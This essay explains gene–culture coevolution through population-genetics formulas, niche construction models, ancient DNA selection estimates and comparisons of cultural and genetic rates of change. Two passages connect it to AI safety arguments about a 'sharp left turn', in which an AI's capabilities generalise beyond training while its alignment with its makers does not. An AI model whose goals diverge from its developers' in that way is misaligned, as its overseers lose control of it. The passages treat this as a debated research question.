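# Gene–culture coevolution and whether culture escaped natural selection's feedback

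## What it would mean for culture to escape natural selection

Gene–culture coevolution is the process in which cultural practices alter natural selection on genes and genetic change alters culture in turn. The usual example is dairy herding. Where people kept dairy herds, adults who could digest fresh milk had an advantage, so the genetic variant for that ability spread, which made herding more beneficial. The study of this process dates to the 1970s and early 1980s, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, began to model what people learn from one another as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) surveys the field that grew out of their work.

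People in that field disagree about whether genes or culture has more control over the other. Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson concluded that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash", because culture cannot in the long run subvert the genetic traits that make cultural learning possible. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, reviewed the same literature and concluded nearly the opposite, that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance. If they are right, culture has in some sense escaped natural selection, but the sense is less clear, and explaining it requires a few terms.

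### Genes, fitness and culture

Natural selection, as Darwin first presented it, requires that parents differ in their ability to survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that cause the difference. Fitness is success in reproducing. Inclusive genetic fitness is success in passing on copies of one's genes, whether through offspring or other relatives. A nephew shares half as much of a woman's distinctive DNA as her own child does, so a childless woman who saves the lives of four nephews does as well, genetically, as if she had raised two children.

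The selection coefficient, written *s*, is the proportional reproductive advantage per generation of carrying an allele. At *s* = 0.02, carriers leave on average 2% more surviving children than everyone else. In the simplest model, which ignores the fact that people have two copies of most genes, the odds of the allele (its frequency *p* divided by 1 − *p*) grow by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, so that after *t* generations

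*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) = (1 + *s*)ᵗ × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀).

An allele that starts at 1% with a 2% advantage therefore needs about 232 generations to reach 50%.

Converting generations into years requires the generation time, the average age at which people conceive their children. Older parents pass on a different mix of new mutations than younger ones do. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, measured that pattern in 1,247 Icelandic families, applied it to about 25 million variants of estimated age, and estimated an average of 26.9 years, give or take 3.4. Fathers averaged 30.7 years and mothers 23.2. *Limited role of generation time changes* tested the method's premise, that shifts in parents' ages account for the historical shifts in mutations, and found that they play only a limited role. This dispute matters little for rough counts,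 since 25 and 27 years lead to the same conclusions. At 26.9 years, the 232 generations come to about 6,200 years.

Culture is typically defined, following Richerson and Boyd, as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from others of their species through teaching, imitation and other social learning. Many animals have culture in this sense, but they mostly lack cumulative culture, socially learned knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets out the minimum conditions: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs introduced by experimenters, but no meerkat has improved on the habit. Homing pigeons do accumulate improvements. When experimenters repeatedly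 replaced the experienced bird of a pair with a novice, the last pairs in the chain flew shorter routes than birds that had flown the same course again and again. But a flight path can't get shorter than a straight line, whereas human techniques branch, combine and acquire new uses. The !Kung in the Kalahari and the Inuit on the tundra have the same kind of brain but entirely different stocks of knowledge.

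Mesoudi and Thornton use "performance" to mean whatever people want from a practice, such as a sharper blade or a handsomer style of dress. Better performance often helps people survive and have children, but it doesn't have to. They point out that the benefit of cumulative culture to genetic fitness is harder to see in societies past the demographic transition (the historical fall from large families to small ones), and that cumulative culture may even reduce fitness there.

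### The loop in four steps

Suppose a people learn to eat a root that lasts through the hungry season. The root contains a mild poison, and soaking removes only some of it. An allele that helps the liver break down the poison has a frequency of 1%.

1. The practice spreads. Neighbours copy the families who have food in the lean months, and within two generations everyone eats the root.
2. The practice changes who reproduces. Until now the allele made no difference to anybody. Now the children who carry it fall ill less often, and carriers raise 2% more children.
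3. Gene frequencies shift. The allele climbs from 1% to 50% in roughly 6,200 years.
4. The shift changes the practice. Since most people can now stand more of the poison, cooks cut the soaking short and farmers plant the root instead of safer crops. The population comes to depend on it, and the allele's advantage grows.

Selection's feedback is the middle of this loop, where a practice affects its bearers' reproduction and so changes gene frequencies in later generations. The planted fields are an example of niche construction, in which organisms change their environment and so change the selection on themselves and their descendants. The fourth step can also take another form. If the root were hard to prepare safely, alleles that made people better at learning from their elders might spread, which would change the capacity for culture in general as well as the one recipe. Without some form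 of the fourth step, culture has driven genetic change, but that change has not affected culture in return, so there is no coevolution.

### Speed, shielding and direction

The loop can break in more than one place, and people who say that culture escaped selection have different breaks in mind.

Escape by speed means that culture changes faster than gene frequencies can follow. Waring and Wood contrast the two to three decades between the births of parents and children with the seconds to decades between learning something and passing it on. Had the delta people dropped the root after a century, the allele's frequency would barely have changed. But a fast-changing culture can still expose people to selection. According to the timeline in *Burn Selection*, innovation in the use of fire has accelerated over the past two million years, and the lifetime risk of a burn has risen with it. Culture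 added a danger in this case, rather than removing one as it does in shielding. The paper also proposes that burns then changed human genes, which is much more debatable.

Escape by shielding means that culture removes the differences in survival or reproduction on which selection acts. Caesarean section is the standard example. Before surgeons could perform it safely, a baby too large for its mother's pelvis often meant death for one or both, but in a hospital today both usually survive. It is not an escape by direction, because it raises the reproduction of the women who have it. Shielding also does not stop gene frequencies from changing. Waring and Wood cite work suggesting that a daughter born by Caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself, because the operation has relaxed the selection that obstructed labour used to impose.

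Escape by direction means that culture spreads behaviour that lowers its bearers' genetic fitness. In monastic celibacy, for example, Christian and Buddhist orders have passed on the practice by teaching newcomers for well over a thousand years, although their members are supposed to have no children. This is not escape by speed, since the vow is old enough for fifty generations of selection. Nor is it escape by shielding, since the difference in reproduction between a monk and his married brother is about as large as such a difference can be. If some heritable trait inclines people towards the monastery, selection works against that trait in every generation. A monk who leaves his share of the land to his brothers may recover part of the genetic loss through his nephews, so inclusive fitness is the right measure. The small families of industrial societies are a milder example on a much larger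 scale.

Waring and Wood cite the pace of learning, modern medicine and falling fertility as evidence of a single trend towards cultural inheritance. The three are hard to combine, because rapid cultural change is compatible with strong selection, and a practice that leaves people with fewer children exposes them to more selection rather than less. The one real link is that fast cultural change can shield genes from selection. In a model by Kevin Laland, a culture that changes fast enough solves a problem before genes have responded to it, and an allele that solves it again then has little advantage. Waring and Wood call this cultural pre-emption. They describe the evidence for it as ubiquitous, but also say that the time spans and populations involved make data hard to collect, and the detailed support they offer is mostly theoretical.

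The question matters in AI safety, where writers use human history as evidence. Some cite humans as a case of capabilities outrunning the process that built them. Selection shaped human brains for reproduction among foragers, and those brains later produced rockets and contraceptives. Nate Soares uses this kind of argument for a "sharp left turn", the hypothesis that an AI's capabilities will suddenly generalise far beyond training while its alignment with its makers' intentions does not. Others, including Quintin Pope, reply that culture explains the human jump and has no counterpart in AI training. Both sides assume that human capabilities grew through culture beyond selection's reach. However, rockets are at most evidence of escape by speed, and contraceptives are at most evidence of escape by direction.

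### A timeline in generations

The more generations have passed since a practice began, the more time selection has had to respond to it. The table uses 25 years per generation for anything older than 250,000 years and 26.9 years for anything more recent. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* adopts the 25-year figure as the median for great apes and humans. The dates for farming, writing and industry are the conventional ones for the places where each began earliest.

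| Event | Years ago | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools (Lomekwi, Kenya) | 3.3 million | 130,000 |
| Fire in use at Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa | 1.79–1.07 million | 72,000–43,000 |
| Deliberate fire-making at Barnham, England | 415,000 | 17,000 |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 12,000 |
| Dispersal from Africa of the ancestors of today's non-Africans | 54,000 | 2,000 |
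| Farming (south-west Asia) | 11,500 | 430 |
| Writing (Mesopotamia) | 5,200 | 190 |
| Industry (Britain) | 250 | 9 |

The early rows are the least certain, and new finds tend to push their dates back. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* treats flaked tools older than Lomekwi's as likely, and the candidates for Lomekwi's toolmakers include *Kenyanthropus* and *Australopithecus*, so toolmaking may well be older than the genus *Homo*. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 32 white and grey small-mammal bones from one layer deep inside the cave. Two independent methods showed that all of them had burned. Wildfire does not reach that far in, so somebody must have carried the fire there, probably from a natural blaze outside. Evidence that people could light a fire comes much later. Nature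 Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) reports that archaeologists at Barnham, a claypit site in Suffolk, found baked soil, heat-shattered handaxes and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives sparks and is rare in the area. The case for deliberate lighting depends heavily on the pyrite. The previous oldest evidence came from French Neanderthal sites only 50,000 years old, so Barnham moved the date back by about 350,000 years.

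For most of the period in the table, culture did not escape natural selection by speed, because it hardly changed. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* reports Oldowan tools, which are simple flaked stones, in layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya dated from 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago. That span is about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Waring and Wood say stone tools stayed the same for nearly two million years. This is slightly overstated, because rough handaxes appear at Wonderwerk around the time of the first fires there and become more regular in later layers. But culture changed slowly enough for genes to keep up, and archaeologists suspect that genes set the pace by limiting what these toolmakers could learn.

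Natural selection has had much less time to act on the practices at the bottom of the table. An allele that stood at 1% when a practice began and has given its carriers a 2% advantage ever since would now be at about 98% if the practice was farming, in the population that started first, but only 1.2% if it was factory work.

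## How a cultural practice changes selection on genes

The 98% figure for farming assumes that the whole population took it up at the start and never gave it up. Few customs spread that evenly. The simplest way to allow for this is to suppose that the allele helps only the people who follow the custom, and to keep track of how many do. Let *c* be the share of the population who follow it, *p* the frequency of the allele, and *s* the allele's selection coefficient among followers. A carrier chosen at random follows the custom with probability *c*, so carriers as a group average 1 + *cs* surviving children for every one that a non-carrier leaves, and the whole population averages 1 + *csp*. The allele's frequency in the next generation is therefore *p*(1 + *cs*)/(1 + *csp*). Because *cs* is small, the change per generation, Δ*p*, is roughly

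Δ*p* ≈ *c* · *s* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when half the population carries the allele and shrinks towards zero when nearly everyone or nearly no one does, because there is then little variation for selection to act on.

In the poisonous root example, *s* is 0.02 and the allele is at 10%. If a tenth of the people eat the root, *c* is 0.1 and the allele gains 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00018 in one generation, rising to 10.018%. If nine-tenths eat it, the allele gains 0.00162 and reaches 10.162%. These small gains compound, so the allele takes about 2,300 generations to climb from 1% to 50% when *c* is 0.1, but about 258 when *c* is 0.9. The slower climb takes 62,000 years, longer than the time since the ancestors of today's non-Africans left Africa. The faster one takes 6,900 years, well within the history of farming.

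Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001) write in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* that all earlier gene–culture models made selection a simple function of the custom's frequency, usually proportional to it, as in the formula here. They think this is generally reasonable. But the formula also assumes that *c* is constant, that carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to follow the custom, and that what earlier generations did has no effect. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result substantially.

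### Genes and customs inherited side by side

Models in which customs change along with genes began with an argument about intelligence. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, describe how public claims that genes determine intelligence drove the Stanford geneticists Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman to work out how much family resemblance could come from what parents teach their children. The pair's 1973 models dealt with resemblance and did not track changes in gene frequencies. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976) added selection in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*.

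In the 1976 model everyone starts life unskilled. One parent does the teaching, and the child's chance of learning the skill depends on that parent's skill and on the child's own genes. Skilled people survive at a rate of 1 + *s* to every 1 for the unskilled. The allele does nothing for survival directly, and yet its frequency changes by

Δ*p* = *s* · *p*(1 − *p*) · (*K*₁ − *K*₂) / (1 + *sK*),

where *K*₁ is the share of skilled people among the allele's carriers, *K*₂ the share among carriers of the rival allele (someone with one of each counts half towards both), and *K* the share in the population. The allele spreads if its carriers have the skill more often than other people. If 60% of them have it against 50% of the rest, the push on the allele is about 0.1 × *s*, the same as the root allele got when only a tenth of the people ate the root.

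Researchers call this dual inheritance. The models track combinations of genes and custom, which Feldman and Laland (1996), in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*, call phenogenotypes. With three genotypes (AA, Aa and aa) and a custom that people either follow or don't, there are six combinations, and the equations give each one's share of the next generation from the shares in this one. In the 1976 model, both alleles can persist indefinitely if people with one copy of each learn the skill more readily than people with two copies of either, and if the skill's advantage is large enough.

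### How faithfully children copy

In the same model, if unskilled parents never have skilled children, the skill lasts only when 1 + *s*, multiplied by the chance that a skilled parent's child learns it, exceeds 1. If *s* is 2%, that chance must be just over 98%. At 99%, the skill settles at about 49% of the population, and at 98% it dies out.

An allele that depends on a custom suffers from the same leak. Suppose everyone eats the root at the start, the children of eaters keep the habit with some fixed probability, and nobody else takes it up. Then *c* shrinks by that factor in every generation. After 300 generations, or about 8,000 years, the formula puts an allele that began at 1% with a 2% advantage at 79% if every child copies, about 63% if 99.9% do, 6% if 99% do, and 1.5% if 95% do. (These figures leave out whatever the custom gains from its followers' larger families, which would raise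 the second one slightly.)

In 1989, Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza applied a full model to milk drinking, the standard case, and found that the spread of the allele for digesting milk depended on how reliably children took up their parents' milk use. In Feldman and Laland's account, the allele became common within 300 generations if the children of milk users were very likely to become users themselves. If a significant proportion did not, the allele spread only under very strong selection, so an allele can benefit its carriers and still fail to spread.

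A copying rate of 99% is hard to achieve, and the one-teacher model is probably too strict. Children also learn from aunts, neighbours and one another, and a family that forgets how to soak the root can relearn the method from neighbours. Selection on the allele can continue whoever does the teaching, as long as the custom stays common for hundreds of generations. Parents may still do much of the teaching. Fogarty and colleagues describe fieldwork by Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza among the Aka, foragers of the Central African Republic, which found that learning from parents was extremely important, a result that later studies repeated.

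The effect of a practice on genes depends on the rules people follow as well as how reliably they pass them on. Feldman, Laland and Jochen Kumm modelled populations in which parents prefer sons and kill, neglect or abort daughters. Feldman and Laland report that this preference can favour genes for conceiving either sex, depending on whether parents replace the daughters they lose. If parents replace each lost daughter by having another child, adult women become scarce, and nearly every surviving daughter finds a husband while some sons do not. Parents with genes that make daughters more likely therefore have more grandchildren, and the ratio at birth shifts towards girls until the adult ratio is even. If parents instead aim for a fixed ratio and do not replace the daughters, those with genes for conceiving sons lose fewer children, so the ratio at birth shifts towards boys and the adult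 ratio remains permanently skewed.

A cultural practice can also select strongly on genes. Parents who want three sons for every daughter, and who conceive three of each, raise only four of their six children. Their fitness is 0.667 of an impartial couple's, a much larger difference than the 2% in the root example. Under such conditions, the model produces substantial genetic change within a handful of generations, though with other settings the custom and the genes cycle for several thousand generations. These results are theoretical, and the review reports no measured change in any human gene to support them.

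### When carriers are likelier to keep the custom

In the root example, only carriers can benefit from the allele, so the relevant *c* is the share of carriers who eat the root. If only a tenth of all people eat the root, because it makes most of them ill, but nine-tenths of carriers do, the allele spreads as fast as it would if nine-tenths of everyone ate it. As it spreads, more people can eat the root without getting ill, and so keep eating it. This is the fourth step of the loop, in which genetic change alters the custom.

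A link of this kind can also spread alleles that have no effect on survival. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, simulated a new custom that raises its followers' fitness by 10% in a population where half the people carry a neutral allele. When a child's parents differ in custom, a child without the allele adopts the new custom half the time, and a child with it does so 75% to 95% of the time. The allele spreads with the custom because its carriers are more likely to follow the custom and so leave more children on average. Geneticists call this hitchhiking when it happens between neighbouring genes. If carriers of a useful allele prefer the old custom, the allele is less likely to establish itself.

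Fogarty and Otto suggest a possible case from Oliver Sacks's book on Pingelap, a Pacific atoll where complete colour-blindness is unusually common. The allele responsible sharpens sight in dim light, and the islanders fish at night, so genes may influence who takes up night fishing.

Low variation in a stretch of DNA is usually taken as a sign that selection favoured a gene there, but in Fogarty and Otto's simulations, selection on a custom left much the same mark. This happened only when genes and preferences were strongly tied or, where children copied the parent they resembled genetically, when the copying was almost perfect. Fogarty and Otto call the plausibility of such values one of the theory's most pressing issues. The 10% advantage they gave the custom is also large.

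### Inherited environments

Sometimes selection depends more on the state of the land than on what people are currently doing. Yam growers in West Africa cut clearings in the rainforest, where rainwater collects in pools. Mosquitoes breed in the pools and spread malaria, which favours the sickle-cell allele. The number of yam growers alone does not predict well how common the allele will be, because the pools also depend on rainfall.

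John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed niche construction theory for cases like this, building on essays by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. They stress that offspring can inherit a changed environment as well as genes, which they call ecological inheritance. The nest a bird builds, for instance, changes selection on its chicks. In people, ecological inheritance overlaps with culture because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the houses, fields and domestic animals that one generation leaves behind also affect what the next one learns.

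Laland and colleagues modelled this with a resource that the custom changes and that in turn affects selection on the gene. The resource, *R*, runs from 0 to 1 and could represent the amount of standing water. It adds ε*R* to the fitness of people with two copies of allele A, ε(1 − *R*) for those with two copies of allele a, and ε√(*R*(1 − *R*)) for those with one of each, where ε sets the strength of the effect. If ε is positive, the resource favours A when *R* is above one half, a when it is below, and neither when it is exactly one half.

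In the simpler of their two versions, *R* is the average share of followers over the last *n* generations:

*R*ₜ = (*c*ₜ + *c*ₜ₋₁ + … + *c*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / *n*.

This delays the change in selection. Suppose *n* is 25 and a whole people takes up the custom at once. After 12 generations, *R* is 0.48 and the resource still favours the old allele. In the thirteenth generation, about 350 years after the custom began, *R* passes one half and selection reverses. Selection would lag in the same way if people gave up the custom.

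The fuller version adds nature's own contribution:

*R*ₜ = *k*₁*R*ₜ₋₁(1 − *gc*ₜ) + *k*₂*c*ₜ + *k*₃.

Here *k*₁ is the part of the resource that lasts from one generation to the next, *g* measures how much followers use up, *k*₂ how much they add, and *k*₃ how much arrives without them. For example, a dry district where clearing the forest makes pools might have *k*₁ = 0.5, *k*₂ = 0.4, *k*₃ = 0.1 and *g* = 0. With nobody clearing, *R* settles at 0.2. Once 37.5% of people clear, *R* passes one half and selection reverses. In a wetter district, with *k*₂ = 0.2 and *k*₃ = 0.3, *R* is already 0.6 with nobody clearing, so the custom only strengthens the existing selection.

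The table shows fitness calculated from values that Laland and colleagues used. The rest of the environment favours A, giving 1.1 to AA, 1 to Aa and 0.9 to aa, and ε is 0.3.

| Resource *R* | AA | Aa | aa | Effect of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Strengthens selection for A |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.05 | Favours neither allele |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.11 | Weakens selection for A |
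| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | Allele a takes over if A starts below two-thirds |

In the last row, people with one copy of each allele have the lowest fitness, so whichever allele is common enough at the start replaces the other. A 30% effect on fitness is far larger than any in the root example. The table shows what the mechanism can do under favourable conditions, and a model of this kind can't establish more than that.

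How often a population reaches those extremes depends on how children choose between customs. If the children of mixed couples are equally likely to choose either option, a custom acts on genes much as a genetically inherited behaviour would. If they favour one option, the custom spreads to everybody or disappears, and *R* goes to one end of its range, where selection is strongest. A custom can disappear even when it helps its followers reproduce. In one run, followers had a fitness of 1.1 against 0.9 for everyone else, but the custom vanished because only a quarter of the children of mixed couples took it up. If children favour one option only very slightly, the custom changes so slowly that selection can drive an allele below one in ten million before turning in its favour, and a small population would probably have lost the allele by then. Laland and colleagues speculate that such losses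 helped early human populations to split into separate species.

Their resource reaches everyone, whether or not they follow the custom, so the model almost entirely lacks the loop's fourth step and isn't coevolution by the strict definition. In *Not by Selection Alone*, Kasser, Lala (who earlier published as Kevin Laland) and colleagues (2025) observe that many uses of the term concern only culture's effect on selection. They would widen it further to cover culture's effects on migration and on drift (random change in gene frequencies). Their example is the Kula ring, a ceremonial exchange network in Melanesia that may have shaped genetic differences between islands by moving people around. None of the formulas above include such effects.

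### Whether standard theory already covers this

Few biologists deny that organisms change their surroundings or that this changes selection. Biologists disagree about whether evolutionary theory had overlooked this. Richard Dawkins explained beaver dams by arguing that selection favours alleles for dam-building because dams help the beavers that carry them. In 2004 he wrote that niche construction was "a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith". A decade later *Nature* printed a pair of essays, one by Laland and others calling for a rethink of evolutionary theory and one by Gregory Wray and others arguing that none was needed because biologists already studied these processes within the existing theory.

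*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) was an adversarial collaboration between Laland and four sceptics. They disagreed about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, whether it matters as much as natural selection in explaining adaptation, and whether its advocates describe standard theory accurately. They traced part of the disagreement to the two sides' different uses of terms such as "evolutionary process".

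The debate was more hostile in 2017, when Gupta, Prasad and colleagues (2017) argued in *Niche construction in evolutionary theory* that evolutionary theory had long allowed for organisms that shape the selection on themselves and on other species. They subtitled the paper "the construction of an academic niche?". Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland (2017) replied in *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target* that the critics were attacking claims the theory doesn't make. They said its proponents had accused biologists of neglecting niche construction as a cause of evolution, not of ignoring nests and dams. Gupta and colleagues answered that they had drawn that distinction themselves. Uller and Helantera (2017) describe the result as parallel literatures with limited and sometimes strained communication between them.

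The advocates have a better case on human customs than on beavers. A dam-building allele might explain why beavers build dams, but no allele for yam-growing explains why people grow yams. The advocates' own page, *Niche construction in the human sciences*, argues that customs come from general abilities such as teaching and language, so they can't be treated as the outward effects of particular genes. A sceptic could accept this and still treat the custom as an outside condition that happens to change, as the formula with *c* does.

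Given the same starting values, both sides would calculate the same path for an allele, because the 2001 model is ordinary population genetics with one more variable. But they would measure different things. A researcher using *c* alone would expect selection to stop when the custom stops, and would compare peoples by how many of their members grow yams. A researcher using *R* would want rainfall records, because they would expect selection to continue as long as the pools remain. Laland and colleagues propose a check of this sort, predicting the frequency of the sickle-cell allele from rainfall and the extent of forest clearing together.

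They also predict that, because people and their ancestors could light fires and build shelters, their bodies should have adapted less to climate than those of other mammals, and later, better-equipped species less than earlier ones. Mammals in warm places tend to be smaller and have longer extremities, and this pattern should be weaker in the human line. In support, they cite a study of 277 African societies, in which most cultural traits followed shared history (language, for instance) more closely than local ecology. That study examined customs, so it does not test the prediction about bodies. Testing that prediction would not settle the dispute either, since a biologist with no interest in niche construction could make the same prediction by treating shelter as part of the climate.

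## How fast culture changes and how fast genes respond

A custom can change gene frequencies only if it, or the environment it creates, lasts as long as selection needs. The formula for an allele's odds, which grow by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, tells us how long that is. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into repeated addition, so the logarithm of the odds rises by ln(1 + *s*) every generation, which for small *s* is almost exactly *s*. Dividing the total rise by the rise per generation gives the time an allele takes to go from frequency *p*₀ to frequency *p*₁:

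*t* ≈ (1/*s*) · ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))].

For a rise from 1% to 50%, the logarithm is ln 99, or about 4.6. An allele with a 0.86% advantage therefore needs about 530 generations, or 14,400 years, and one with a 4.4% advantage needs about 104 generations, or 2,800 years.

These two values come from *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), which estimated selection coefficients from the DNA of 15,836 ancient people. The first is the median among alleles with strong evidence of selection, and the second is one of the highest. The paper's *s* differs from the *s* in the formula because its equation uses time units of two generations, so the logarithm of the odds rises by only *s*/2 per generation. This matches a common convention in which *s* is the advantage of having two copies of an allele, and one copy gives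 half as much. The times therefore double, to about 1,070 generations (29,000 years) for the median allele and 209 (5,600 years) for the strongly favoured one.

One example from Akbari and colleagues allows a rough check of the doubling. A variant of the immune gene *TYK2* that makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis fell from about 9% to 3% over about the last 3,000 years, with an *s* of 1.9% against it. At their assumed 29 years per generation, the doubled formula gives about 3,500 years for that fall and the plain formula about 1,800. Other alleles fit the doubled formula less well, partly because the plotted frequencies still include the effects of migration, so the equation is better evidence for the doubling than the examples are.

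Farming is about 430 generations old. In that time, an allele with the median selective advantage would have risen in frequency from 1% to about 6%, or from 20% to about 61%.

### How fast artefacts change

The speed of cultural change is harder to measure than that of genetic change. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, most of them North American, for measurements such as the length of arrow points, the thickness of cooking pots, the depth of pit houses and the width of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals, taken from fossils and living populations, leaving out laboratory animals and populations that people had disturbed.

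He expressed both in darwins, a unit that measures proportional change per million years:

rate = |ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)| / Δ*t*,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If pot walls thin from 8 mm to 7 mm in 200 years, the rate is about 670 darwins.

The average was 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these averages are misleading because a measured rate depends heavily on the interval. If an arrow point lengthens by 10% in one century and shrinks back in the next, its rate of change is about 950 darwins in each century but zero over both. Longer intervals hide more of these reversals, and neither a finch's beak nor an arrow can keep growing indefinitely. Perreault found that cultural rates fall with the interval just as biological ones do. Archaeologists usually measure recent change over shorter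 intervals, which partly explains why technology seems to have sped up since prehistory.

He therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two at the same interval.

| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,000 | 76,000 | 1 |
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.85 | 5.7 |

Over a thousand years, a typical artefact measurement changes by about 42% and a typical animal measurement by about 6%. The ratio between the two rises by roughly half for every tenfold increase in the time interval.

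The animals in this comparison include species that breed within months, whereas humans take decades. Perreault repeated the analysis using change per generation, with a human generation set at 20 years and the fossils left out. His fitted values imply that, over intervals of one to 1,000 years, artefacts change 35 to 42 times as fast as the bodies of animals that breed as slowly as humans. This ratio is more relevant to human genes but less secure, because some of the standard errors printed with it are inconsistent with the significance levels beside them.

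Perreault thinks his sample probably understates rapid cultural change, because he used only cases where the population seemed continuous. When pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in. Some short-term changes in animals may also come from better feeding or other direct effects of the environment, with no genetic change. And the size of objects may be a poor guide to how fast institutions or beliefs change.

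### Pope's count of learning steps

In the debate about AI, Pope (2023) gives a much larger figure in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimating that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, where an update is one small adjustment during learning, comparable to one step in training a neural network. Over a 20-year generation, or 631 million seconds, that comes to about 1.26 billion updates. He then assumes that only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture, which leaves the equivalent of 126,000 updates. He counts evolution as making one update per generation.

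The result depends on the assumed surviving fraction, which nobody has measured. If one part in a million survives, the ratio falls to about 1,300, and if only one part in a billion survives, culture and genes change at about the same pace. Pope considers his inputs conservative and adds that a brain update probably gathers information more efficiently than a round of selection. That may be true, but a round of selection acts on many parts of the genome at once, so counting it as a single step probably understates its effect.

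Pope's 100,000 and Perreault's 5.7 don't contradict each other, because Pope estimates how much learning is available to culture, while Perreault measures how fast some of its products changed. A potter who spends her life learning to make her grandmother's pots goes through more than a billion updates on Pope's count, but if her pots are as thick as her grandmother's, Perreault's rate is zero. A count of learning steps is a reasonable starting point for explaining the jump in human capabilities, but it doesn't show whether a given custom changed too quickly for genes to respond.

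### What genes can follow

That depends on how long the custom lasts. If an allele's advantage varies from generation to generation, the logarithm of its odds changes by the sum of all the advantages and disadvantages along the way:

ln(odds after *T* generations) − ln(odds at the start) ≈ *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_T.

If one custom favours an allele for twenty generations and another opposes it equally for the next twenty, the allele returns to its starting frequency. To double an allele's odds, its advantages in each generation must add up to about 0.69. This takes 35 generations, or about 930 years, at a steady advantage of 2%, and about 4,300 years at 0.43%, the median advantage per copy in the ancient DNA.

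Some traditions last long enough for genes to respond. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths have made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and that hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used microliths, very small stone blades, for more than 3,000 years. If each tradition had given the carriers of some allele a 2% advantage, an allele that started at 10% would have reached about 16% by the end of the sword tradition and 50% by the end of the microliths. A fashion with the same effect that lasted a century would have raised it to 10.7%.

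Genes respond to the parts of a culture that persist while others change. In Perreault's sample, the thickness of Missouri cooking pots changed at rates of up to 17,000 darwins, but people went on cooking in pots. No allele could have kept pace with the thickness, but one that helped people live on boiled food could have spread the whole time. The anthropologist John Hawks makes a similar point about herding in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, where he writes that cultural transmission gave the dairying diet "staying power" over thousands of years. Fast cultural change in general is therefore weak evidence that culture escaped selection by changing too fast, and the case has to be made separately for each custom.

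The direction of selection can also reverse. The *TYK2* variant rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then declined. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the diseases people faced had changed. Someone who compared only the variant's frequencies before the rise and after the decline would see a gain of about three percentage points, and would badly underestimate how strongly selection had acted on it.

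### One new mutation and many small shifts

The time formula also shows that a favored allele spends most of its spread while it is still rare. In an example from Barton (2016), an allele that starts at one in 100,000 with a 1% advantage takes about 930 generations to reach 10%, but only about 440 more to reach 90%. A new mutation starts as a single copy and is also likely to disappear by chance before it becomes common. By a standard approximation, a mutation with a 2% advantage has only about a 4% chance of surviving those early generations.

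Alleles that are already common avoid both problems. A population may have kept them from an earlier period, when they were neutral or useful for something else, or may acquire them by mixing with other peoples. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* argues that when separate populations merge, each brings variants that have already undergone selection elsewhere, and these enter the mixed population at intermediate frequencies.

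The advantage is greatest for traits that depend on many genes. The average of such a trait is a sum over all the DNA sites that affect it. Each site contributes its allele's effect times the allele's frequency, doubled because everybody has two copies. Suppose that 1,000 sites affect a trait, that the allele that raises the trait has a frequency of 50% at each site, and that each copy adds 0.03 standard deviations. Suppose also that people one standard deviation above the average leave 3.3% more children. Each allele then has a reproductive advantage of only about 0.1%, and takes 40 generations to go from 50% to 51%. But over those 40 generations, or about 1,100 years, the trait's average rises by 1,000 × 2 × 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.6 standard deviations.

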